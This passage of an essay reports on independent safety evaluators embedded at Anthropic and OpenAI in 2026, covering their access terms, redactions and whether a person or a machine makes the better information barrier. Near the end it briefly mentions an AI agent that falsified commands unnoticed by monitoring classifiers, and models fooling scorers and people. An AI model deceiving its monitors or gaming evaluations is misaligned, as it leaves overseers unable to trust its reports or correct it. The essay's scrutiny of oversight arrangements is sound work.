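In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

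In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that important evidence was missing. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

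METR's team in effect acted as a human information barrier. It took in secret data and released an agreed kind of answer, for example that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Byrne's committee is like a warhead inspector who sees a green light, except that the committee can ask METR how it reached its answer.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may report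 publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings. But Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The model that did most of the damage in July was internal-only, so under these terms the public could not have read an assessment of it.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of those limits. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

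Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Nightingale's researchers also think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security flaws, but other companies may have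 the same flaw and would also have to wait to learn of it.

### A machine or a person

One argument for using a machine is that volatile memory can be erased between jobs, whereas a person who has read the secrets of four competing companies can't forget them before taking the next job. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods. A machine also has no working relationship to protect. METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

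People and their organisations are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but counted both incidents as near misses. A machine custodian would attract the same attackers, and the rivals would also have to trust its hardware. Its advantage over people may be greatest between hostile states, which are unlikely to let each other's assessors work in their laboratories.

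The argument for using a person instead of a machine is that an incident has to be investigated before it can be compared. METR's team asked for data it had not received, corrected its own misreadings, and distinguished between fooling a scorer and fooling people, a distinction that no prepared yes-or-no question covered. An assessor who is refused something can also say so publicly, whereas a machine could report a missing file only if its designers had known to expect it.

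The assessors already depend on machines. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied for free. Greenblatt estimates that the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. The classifiers missed the falsified commands of the agent that had started the message board.

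The two approaches could also work together. An assessor inside each company could study the records and fill in the agreed form, and a program short and simple enough for both sides to read could compare the forms. The assessors would vouch for the input, which no information barrier can do, and nobody would need to see both companies' secrets. But the assessors would need enough access to fill in the form honestly, and permission to release the answer. Transluce's present terms would probably bar it from publishing even a one-word answer about an internal-only model.
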